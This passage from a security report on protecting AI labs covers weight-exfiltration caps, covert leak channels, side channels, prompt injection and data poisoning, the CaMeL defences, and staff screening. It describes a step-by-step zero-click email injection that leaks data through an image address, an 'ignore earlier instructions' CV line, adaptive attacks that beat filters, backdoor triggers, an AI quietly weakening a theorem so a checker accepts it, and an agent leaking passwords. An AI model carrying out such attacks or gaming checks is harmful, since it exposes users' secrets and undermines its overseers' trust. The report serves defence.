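Other teams closed part of this gap within three weeks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. The glibc code is considerably harder to analyse than code built for RISC-V, with one routine for comparing two pieces of text taking 316 instructions instead of 14. The theorem still assumes a particular processor model and a program with one thread.

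On 10 November Google DeepMind published proofs about the messaging app Signal's encryption library for ARM processors. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) aims for much more than the absence of crashes. The proofs show, for instance, that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages, and they connect this to the machine code that a phone runs. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are few enough for a team to read.

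Neither the October proofs nor Zellic's cover threads, which is a more serious gap for AI laboratories. Software for training or running a large model does thousands of things at once on many machines, and errors in the order of events are among the hardest to find or to rule out by proof.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk moves to the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect evidence that AI is much less reliable at writing specifications than proofs. One research team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that many data centres use to coordinate their machines. Claude returned essentially a model from a well-known research paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about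 46% for agreement with the real program.

An AI rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to make the theorem easier. In one example, a system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It restricted x to whole numbers without saying so. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim is never tested and the checker accepts it. A security theorem could fail in the same way if it assumed conditions that never occur.

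Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to argue that specifications need experts. But most of their examples come from other people's research, and the bounds check shows how easily the problem arises. The Anthropic project avoided much of the problem by starting from fuzz tests that people had already written.

Even a good specification covers only the code it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of a compression program exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the support code underneath it. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* reports that thieves took about $128 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Balancer in November 2025, although engineers had verified parts of it. Around 80% of one year's losses in that industry began with causes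 such as stolen keys and tricked staff, which no proof about code would have prevented. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream and is optimistic about it, but doesn't find the words "formally verified" very reassuring on their own.

### An old method at a new price

The October and November results rely on old logic. Alan Turing described how to check a program by proof in 1949, and the seL4 team had finished its first complete proof by 2009. Rocq would have accepted the 180 million lines a decade ago if anyone had had the resources to write them. Those who think new foundations are needed could still claim the results as the breakthrough they were waiting for. Nevo's proposed national sprint, for example, included research on formal verification.

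Verification is better described as a known method that became affordable because of a breakthrough in AI. That supports people who want to apply known methods fully, but it also undercuts their usual advice, because patching looks like the weaker half of that advice. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders could stop racing to fix the next flaw if AI can prove that whole classes of flaws are absent. Galois sells verification, and its claim is too strong for software with threads and no clear specification, but it is already close to true for libraries that read untrusted files.

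Formal verification is currently feasible for only a small share of a data centre's software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer choice for verification projects, and classes anything over a million lines as high-risk. Twenty programs of 200,000 lines each would total 4 million lines, which is a tenth of the size of the Linux kernel and would be a few per cent of all the software a data centre runs.

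Work on verifying the Linux kernel has barely started. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a proof that one part of one driver never fails in an uncontrolled way, whatever input it gets. The company also put all 92,000 lines of the kernel's Rust code, about 0.2% of the kernel, through the first stage of its process. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, connected with RAND, to verify about 1,200 lines of the kernel's WireGuard code, which sets up encrypted connections. If the attempt fails, the team will document exactly where the tools fell short.

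Verifying even a few per cent of a laboratory's software could help a lot if it is the right part. A laboratory could run a small verified kernel underneath its ordinary software to isolate the programs that handle model weights. An attacker who took over a driver would then still have to get past verified code to reach the weights. This design works only if the hardware enforces the separation, and it doesn't protect against flaws in the programs that handle the weights. Those programs would also need to be small, which today's are not.

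Gekker and colleagues similarly propose verifying specific properties, such as the absence of any unauthorised way to send data out. A program that only counts and limits the bytes leaving a network could be a few thousand lines long, with a specification that fits on a page.

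## Can theft be stopped at the exit?

Model weights are so large that a device that limits outgoing bytes can protect them even after an intruder has taken over the servers that run the model. Stealing a trillion-weight model requires sending out two terabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a diplomatic cable. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data that a laboratory's servers can upload at a level high enough for the model's answers but too low for its weights.

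If outbound traffic is capped at 1 MB per second, stealing two terabytes of model weights takes 23 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection and nobody notices. A thief who can compress the weights tenfold needs only 2.3 days.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 TB | After 10-fold compression | After 160-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MB per second | 14 hours | 1.4 hours | 5 minutes |
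| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10 KB per second | 6.3 years | 231 days | 14 days |

The last column uses the most extreme figure from research on compressing weights for theft, and nobody has shown that a model still works after being compressed that much.

The cap is useful even if it only delays theft. Downloadable models trail the leading ones by roughly four to eight months, so a model that takes longer than that to copy out will have lost much of its value by the time the thief has all of it.

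### Enclaves with a narrow exit

Thiergart and colleagues make such a cap the last line of defence in their draft SL5 standard. Each weight enclave occupies a single site, and hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. A thief who got the weights past the cap would still have to move them from the laboratory's internal research network across an air gap to the outside world.

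A laboratory that uses its model only internally can accept a low cap on outgoing data. At 4 bytes per token, a cap of 10 KB per second allows 2,500 tokens per second, or about 216 million a day, far more than a few hundred researchers could read. AI agents could produce more than that, but much of their output can stay inside the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or having the strongest model send out only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

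The draft says the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. It doesn't say how low the cap should be, because that depends on the attacker and the size of the model.

### A public service needs a wider exit

A popular chatbot may not meet that condition. If it sends out 10 million tokens per second at 4 bytes each, that is 40 MB per second, or about 630 times the size of the weights over a year. A thief couldn't use the whole connection without cutting off the customers, but even a tenth of it would be enough to send the two terabytes of weights in six days. In the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the proposal's defenders called it a core assumption of the method that a laboratory's most capable model would send out about as much data as its weights contain, and they thought this reasonably likely.

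The laboratory can lower the cap by compressing the answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shrank chatbot text to about a tenth of its size with a small language model tuned to the topic. The sender and receiver both use the small model to predict each next token, so the sender transmits only the information the predictions don't supply. That would reduce 40 MB per second to about 4 MB per second. But both sides must compute exactly the same predictions, and tiny rounding differences between chips can garble the rest of a message. If a thief also compresses the weights tenfold, stealing them would take as long as it did before the cap was lowered.

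The same researchers tested a method that lets out much less data. A weaker model, whose output is not capped, writes the answer and ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strongest model sends back only ten bits, one for each question. If a service gives 20,000 answers per second, the strongest model sends 25 KB per second. At that rate, sending out two terabytes uncompressed would take two and a half years.

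With the ten bits, the weaker model corrected 23 to 72% of its mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that the stronger model could solve. Much of this improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. On school maths problems, it corrected 19% of its mistakes when it answered its own questions and 23% when the stronger model answered them. The stronger model could also see the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. Customers who pay for the best model would probably notice the difference between its answers and the weaker model's corrected ones.

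### How far a thief can compress the weights

A study from January 2026 estimates how much compression would help a thief. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an intruder already controls the servers and hides the weights in answers to fake customer accounts. The theft fails if anyone detects it before the last piece has left. Their model of success has two steps:

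days needed = compressed size ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of output that can hide data)

chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^(days needed)

The following results are for a model with 1.8 trillion weights and up to 200,000 accounts, where a tenth of the output can hide data and the chance of detection is 0.1% each day.

| What each account receives per day | Days, no compression | Chance of success | Days, 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
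|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| The same text and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

When a service sends only text, a thief will almost certainly fail to steal the model's weights without compressing them, but will probably succeed with compression. When the service also sends images and speech, it sends so much data that the thief hardly needs compression. A laboratory could therefore produce images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

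The daily chance of detection is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. At 1% a day, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time. The model also assumes that a thief who sends more data is no more likely to be caught.

The study's measurements support less compression than its headline figures suggest. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it a little further to recover performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. Their model of theft uses 32-fold compression, but the closest they tested was 28-fold, which lowered the score to 48.4%.

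A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Its score dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% at 7-fold compression and to 48.5% at about 10-fold. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. The 160-fold figure comes from a test on Llama-3-70B that measured only how close the compressed numbers were to the originals, not whether the model could still answer questions.

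Tenfold compression is a reasonable planning assumption on this evidence. But the study also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, and engineers who build a cap into a data centre have to allow for compression improving later. For the theft of a two-terabyte model to take a year even with 160-fold compression, the cap would have to be about 400 bytes per second.

### Checking that the answers are the model's own

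A laboratory that can't limit outgoing traffic enough to prevent theft can make it harder to hide stolen data in that traffic. A language model usually chooses each token at random from several plausible ones. An intruder who controls the server can use those choices to encode data, for example by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1 wherever either word would fit. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice with a customer account can extract the data from it.

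The server's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the seed and having a separate, trusted server recheck a secret random sample of answers. If the recheck with that seed produces "large" but the customer received "big", someone may have tampered with the answer. Checking a finished answer is several times more efficient than writing one, because the trusted server can process all the tokens at once.

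Rounding differences between runs make the right choice uncertain for about 2% of tokens, and an intruder can still hide data in those tokens. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data. For a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1 TB a day, this lengthens the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. Compressing the model 14-fold would cut this to two weeks. The guarantee also assumes that the intruder has no other way to get data out and cannot tamper with the trusted server or the logs.

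Honest answers contain mismatches too, so an alarm that reacts to single tokens can go off constantly. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, instead add up evidence over many answers. Their monitor's score starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches occur more often than in honest traffic, falls when they don't, and sets off the alarm at 200. As long as traffic stays like the sample used to set up the monitor, an honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off the alarm.

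The monitor caught every simulated intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are almost tied, but these leaks are much harder to detect. On one of the four models, the monitor detected none of them within 250 answers, at leak rates of up to 0.03 bits per token. If a service produced 10 million tokens per second and all of them carried stolen data at that rate, leaking two terabytes would take about 20 months, or six weeks if the data were compressed 14-fold. Longer monitoring might catch some of these leaks.

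### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of altering the weights to protect them. The least effective was extra training that makes the weights harder to compress, which would lengthen a theft by only 3 to 10%.

Another defence keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model behaves the same but pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. For example, a server could double one number and halve the number it gets multiplied by, leaving the product unchanged. The researchers found that a thief can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form. They recovered a working version of one layer with few resources, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

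They had the most success with a watermark, a hidden 128-bit message in the weights that can record where and when a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the message survived further training without an error. They did not test whether it survives a thief's deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it could show which data centre a leaked copy came from, which would help a government that wants to punish the thief. Someone has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, so it wouldn't expose a state that runs the model in secret.

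*CloakLM* presents a defence against someone who can read a GPU's memory from outside, such as another customer in the same data centre. A model's weights normally sit in memory in a predictable order, and the researchers reassembled 11 GB of a model from a raw copy of the memory in about eight hours. CloakLM scatters the weights in small blocks and periodically moves them. With this defence in place, the researchers couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in the same time. They measured no slowdown in normal use.

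CloakLM's protection depends on the thief not knowing where the blocks are. An intruder who controls the server's software can look up their locations, so CloakLM doesn't help against the break-ins that a bandwidth cap is meant for. Its stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and a better method of matching the blocks might reduce the work it imposes on a thief.

### Leaks that bypass the network

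A cap on network traffic doesn't limit what leaves by other routes. Chips give off faint radio waves that vary with the numbers they process. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe at the exposed chip of a small Nvidia computer to recover all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny neural network. A trillion-weight model has about 3.5 billion times as many weights. The attack also relied on inputs chosen to isolate one weight at a time, which doesn't work on language models.

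In another test, Horvath and colleagues put an antenna a metre from a graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a language model with a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say that exploiting the distant signal is "not yet practical" and that recovering a full model remains a hard problem.

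Metal shielding would stop the distant leak, and the draft SL5 standard already requires shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. A company that adapts a published model by changing a small share of its weights has more reason to worry, because a thief would need to recover only the changed weights.

Shared hardware can leak information through timing. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of two customers using different GPUs in the same server. When one GPU moves a lot of data through the server's main memory, the other GPU's reads from that memory slow down slightly. Two cooperating programs could use this slowdown to send 20 bits per second. At that rate, sending two terabytes would take about 25,000 years.

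An eavesdropper could use the timing to estimate the length of a model's answers to other customers almost perfectly, and to detect refusals with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. This worked when the model moved data through main memory steadily. One common production setup, which moved data in bursts, didn't leak enough to measure. Placing customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminates the signal, and a laboratory that doesn't share its servers with strangers avoids this kind of eavesdropping.

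An attacker who tampers with hardware before delivery can build a leak into it. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) added a hidden circuit to a wireless device, and the device then sent out its AI model's weights through a concealed channel. They recovered four models this way. The attack needs a device with a radio, and Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless equipment from the rooms that hold protected systems.

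It may be affordable to limit all these physical leaks together. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that manufacturing cost would not prevent engineers from limiting hidden signals from server racks to around kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, two terabytes would take about 500 years to leak, or 36 after 14-fold compression. The argument is about what engineers could build, and it still needs to be tested on a working data centre.

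Data can leave much faster on a portable drive. At 1 GB per second, an employee could copy two terabytes in 33 minutes. Brown and colleagues' theft model leaves this case out. The SL5 draft can't ban drives, because it requires laboratories to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the cap. Some drives will therefore leave the enclave for legitimate reasons, and the guards will have to distinguish them from unauthorized ones. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive only if the thief doesn't also get the key.

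### What a cap costs, and what still gets out

The cap could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the weights. At 1 MB per second, a single two-terabyte exchange would take 23 days, and ordinary training needs thousands of exchanges. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so the sites would have to ship drives to each other. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of training that exchanges updates by drive once a day. If no such method works, a laboratory would need enough power and chips at one site for the whole training run.

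Almost any useful cap on outgoing data still lets small secrets out. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, so it takes 32 microseconds to send at 1 MB per second. Hidden at 0.03 bits per token, the key would fit in about 17 answers of 500 tokens, and even the 20-bit-per-second timing channel could carry it in 13 seconds. A cap of 10 KB per second would let out 86,400 patient records a day if each were 10 KB. A written description of a new training method could leave just as quickly.

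## Can AI systems safely read material from outside?

A cap on outgoing data lets small secrets through, and an attacker may not have to break in to get one. If an AI assistant can read a secret, an email containing the right instruction may be enough to make the assistant send the secret out. Engineers call this *prompt injection*. They can make these attacks succeed less often and limit the damage when they do, but nobody has found a way to ensure that language models never follow planted instructions.

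### One channel for instructions and data

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiting program that sends a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the text of the CV. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It has no separate input for commands, so it may follow either one.

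A chatbot misled by text it reads gives a wrong answer. An agent can do more harm, because it holds login credentials, uses tools and remembers earlier work. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares agents with ordinary online services, in which fixed code determines the next step. An agent's next step depends partly on what it has just read, so anyone who can get it to read their text has some control over it. Confidential computing doesn't solve this, because attestation shows which program is running, and text can mislead an agent without changing its program.

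### An email that nobody opens

Suppose a manager uses an AI assistant that can read the manager's email and the company's files. A competitor wants to know the company's bid for a contract.

1. The competitor sends the manager an email that looks like an advertisement. A hidden paragraph tells any AI assistant to find the bid price and add an image to its answer, with the price at the end of the image's web address.
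2. The manager ignores the email. The next day, the manager asks the assistant to summarise the week's messages about the contract.
3. The assistant searches the mailbox and retrieves the competitor's email along with the real ones. All of them go into one prompt.
4. The model follows the hidden paragraph. It looks up the price, 4,200,000, and adds an image whose address ends in those digits.
5. To display the image, the manager's computer requests that address from the competitor's server, which records the request and therefore the price.

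The manager clicked on nothing, and the competitor never logged in.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three real attacks of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. Each began with an email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code. Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated area where Copilot works, but it failed. The company fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026.

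### How much data has actually leaked

Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw, EchoLeak, a year earlier. It became public in June 2025 and also needed only an email. Its discoverers showed that it could expose internal memos and strategy documents (SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025)). In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) described a later Copilot flaw that could expose emails, files and one-time login codes if a victim clicked a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links might have missed it.

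The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that a security firm extracted company data from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce by typing instructions into public website forms. Both companies issued patches.

These are mostly demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and Cato, the security company behind the ReLeak research, knows of no real attacks using its method. That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have trouble noticing an attack. The assistant has permission to read everything it reads, and computers load images routinely. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) also relays reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint in late April that attackers were planting instructions aimed at AI systems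 in everyday use.

An agent with too much access can also leak secrets without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables stored on the PC and leaked working passwords. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, but better resistance to planted text would not have.

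### Poisoned training data

Prompt injection affects a model in use, and its effect normally ends once the planted text is no longer in the prompt. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants material in a model's training data, so the effect stays in the weights.

An attacker could publish thousands of code samples in which a rare comment always comes just before a faulty password check. A model trained on them might write the faulty check whenever it sees that comment and write good code the rest of the time. Engineers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. Tests would probably miss it unless they included the comment, and a developer who found it might have to retrain the model.

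Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and attackers can plant instructions in them. Those instructions can affect later conversations until the owner deletes the notes. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a Copilot flaw from August 2026 that involved planting material in the assistant's lasting memory.

A laboratory whose models do its research has reason to worry about both kinds of attack, because it trains on outside data and its agents read outside code and documents. Thiergart and colleagues warn in their draft SL5 standard that hostile text could sabotage research or help an attacker steal a model. They also mention code written to deceive AI code reviewers. Such code is a serious problem for their own design, which allows only tested and signed code to run in the enclave with the weights. If an AI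 reviewer helps decide what gets signed, a comment that deceives the reviewer could get an attacker's program into the enclave.

### Screening what comes in

Detecting hostile content is the one problem for which Thiergart and colleagues call for research breakthroughs. In the meantime, they require a procedure with three stages:

1. All data from outside goes into a staging area that is physically separate from the laboratory's internal systems.
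2. Automated detectors screen it, including images, sound, video, code and configuration files. The detectors apply stricter thresholds to riskier material, such as training data. Data that passes can move inside.
3. Anything that a detector flags or can't process stays in quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample.

If a laboratory brings in 10 million files a month and its detectors wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about 10,000 files to check. At five minutes each, that is about 833 hours a month, or five full-time jobs, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

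Reviewers mostly see what the detectors have flagged. If an attacker plants 250 poisoned files and the detectors catch 90% of them, 25 get through unreviewed. The other 225 should alert the reviewers to the attack. For such cases, the draft requires laboratories to keep samples of hostile material and record which version of a detector screened which data, so that they can rescan old data with a better one. But a skilled attacker would first test the poisoned files against similar detectors and send only those that pass, so the reviewers might never learn of the attack.

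### Training and filtering against a patient attacker

Developers have tried to make models resist planted instructions by adding warnings to the prompt, training the models on examples of attacks, or putting a separate filter in front of them. Many of these defences did very well in their designers' tests, which mostly used fixed lists of known attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt. In their search attack, a language model wrote variants of a planted text, the researchers tried them on the defended system, and the model then wrote new variants of those that came closest to working. They also trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it when the attacks succeeded, and held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

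| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
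| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against the third. The contest's participants did at least as well as the software. The search attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

The successful texts show why filters struggle. One was a note saying that a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. Nothing in it looks like an attack, since real companies have rules like that. A filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate office email.

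MELON runs the model on the outside material twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the action probably came from the material rather than the user. Nasr and colleagues got around this by adding a sentence to the planted text that told any system making a summary to ignore the planted instructions. The model then took the harmful action only in the first run.

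These rates come from tests with determined attackers who had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and who in some tests could also see the filter's confidence scores. Someone who emails a company gets much less feedback, but they can buy the same commercial assistant, practise on it in private and send only the version that works. Even a low failure rate may be too high for an assistant that reads every incoming message. If a model follows one planted instruction in a hundred and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 different emails has a 95% chance that at least one works.

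The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist attacks better. Nasr and colleagues include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had no commercial reason to make their own products look weak. The team still considers filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Using them this way is reasonable as long as nobody gives an assistant more access because it has a filter.

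### Why there may never be a complete fix

Web developers once had a similar problem with databases. A website might build a database command that included the name a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command instead could read or change the whole database. This attack, called SQL injection, was common around 2010 and is now rare. Developers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

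David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to give some text priority or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology doesn't enforce these distinctions. Both methods make attacks harder without guaranteeing that they will fail. He advises companies to distrust any product whose seller claims that it can "stop" prompt injection.

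The argument applies to current language models. It doesn't rule out a future design with a real boundary between instructions and data, which is roughly the research outcome hoped for in the SL5 draft. But it is hard to see how such a boundary could be complete in a useful assistant. Someone who asks an assistant to follow a recipe wants it to treat the recipe as instructions, and only the meaning of the request distinguishes this from an attack.

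David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who shouldn't have them. Many companies already treat staff in much the same way, requiring a second signature on large payments because a forged email can deceive an accounts clerk.

### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

An attacker can steal private data through an AI assistant that has access to the data, reads material the attacker may have written, and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft but makes the assistant less useful.

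| What the designer removes | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Research a subject on the web and email the results | Answers based on the user's own files |
| Material from outside | Search company files and write to customers | Summaries of incoming email and web pages |
| Every way out | Summarise files, incoming email and saved web pages | Sending messages, opening links, loading images from other sites |

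David C passes on a more flexible rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant could normally send messages and open files for its user, but while reading a stranger's email, it could do only what the company would let that stranger do. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, so it works even if the model treats everything in the email as true.

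Companies that build agents would need a standard way to write such rules. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this project third in importance. The hard part is making the rules detailed enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent's isolated environment allows email at all, a planted instruction can make the agent send secrets in a plausible-looking message. The rules therefore have to cover not only which tools an agent may use, but also where each piece of data came from and where it is going.

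### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies rules of this kind. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a simple job, in which a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. In plain words, the plan looks like this:

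```
messages = read the "general" channel
address  = ask the second model for Bob's email address in messages
send "Meeting at 3pm" to address
```

1. A first model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It writes the whole plan before anything reads the channel.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It fetches the messages and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
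3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools and cannot give the planner instructions.
4. The interpreter stores the address with its own tags, which show that it came from the channel.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short program that looks at the action, the data and the tags and answers "allow" or "deny".

An attacker might post a message in the channel that tells AI assistants to send out the payroll file. The quarantined model may be tricked by it, but that model can't send files and the plan doesn't mention payroll, so separating the two models is enough to stop this attack.

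A smarter attacker posts a message saying that Bob has a new email address, and gives the attacker's own. The plan then runs as written and sends the meeting time to the attacker. Separation alone doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also uses tags, which let a policy block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source.

The policy also refuses when the address really is Bob's, because the real address comes from the same channel. The user then has to confirm the address, or the company has to keep a trusted directory. If the assistant asks for confirmation too often, people will start to approve everything without reading it, and the confirmation step will no longer protect them.

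CaMeL would make the manager's assistant safer only if the designers had thought of images. The quarantined model could still put the competitor's image address into its summary. To stop the leak, the designers would have to treat displaying the summary as an action with its own policy, such as blocking images from other sites.

### What the design leaves open

CaMeL protects an assistant's actions better than the accuracy of what it tells the user, because a quarantined model can still return false information. If an attacker's email gets that model to report that a customer cancelled an order, CaMeL will pass the false report to the user without breaking any rule.

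CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted. If a user pastes a suspicious email into the request, the planner reads the attacker's text. Data poisoning could affect the planner directly, since a backdoor is in the weights before any request arrives. The policies would still apply to a bad plan, so they are worth having even for a model that reads nothing from outside.

Planning before reading reduces usefulness the most. The planner can handle "find Bob's address" because the steps don't depend on what the messages contain, but it can't plan for "do what my boss asks in this morning's email" without reading the email. An agent that fixes software has a similar problem because each error message determines what to try next. Designers can let such an agent read first and plan afterwards, but then an attacker can influence the plan again.

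*Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that CaMeL can't offer strong guarantees because its plans are written in a restricted version of the programming language Python, some of whose features make it hard to analyse in advance where data will go.

Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this with CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks the plan before it runs. CaMeLoT maps every state the plan can reach and tests rules against all the paths. In their example, an agent that responds to security alerts may disconnect a computer only with approval. CaMeL would check for approval when the agent tried to disconnect it, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT finds the path without approval at the start and asks the planner to repair the plan. It can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent resolves or passes on every ticket it opens.

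CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Someone also has to write the rules. CaMeLoT can use a language model to extract some of them from ordinary English, but AI is much less reliable at writing specifications than at satisfying them, as Tolmach and Klaus found for software. A company would probably want people to write the rules that protect its most sensitive data.

Laboratories can accept these limits most easily where they matter most, because an agent seldom needs both access to the weights and the ability to read untrusted web pages. The SL5 draft applies this separation to research experiments. It allows models to write and run code that nobody has fully reviewed, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. These limits don't help with training data, because a model has to learn from outside material to be useful, and no permission rule can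 keep what it learns out of its weights.

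## People, suppliers, cost and time

Even if a company takes permissions away from its AI agents, some people still need the access to install the chips, hold the encryption keys and approve the code that runs next to the model weights. A state that can't get past a verified program or a capped network connection can bribe one of those people or threaten their relatives. It can also tamper with a server before the company receives it.

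### Two people for every sensitive step

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job at a laboratory to one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how close the person doing it gets to the protected models and the systems that guard them.

| Level | What the company asks of the person |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring |
| 3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
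| 4 | Also give an interview, name referees for interview and report travel |
| 5, custodians of the weights | Also follow special custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

Staff at every level complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company rescreens them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

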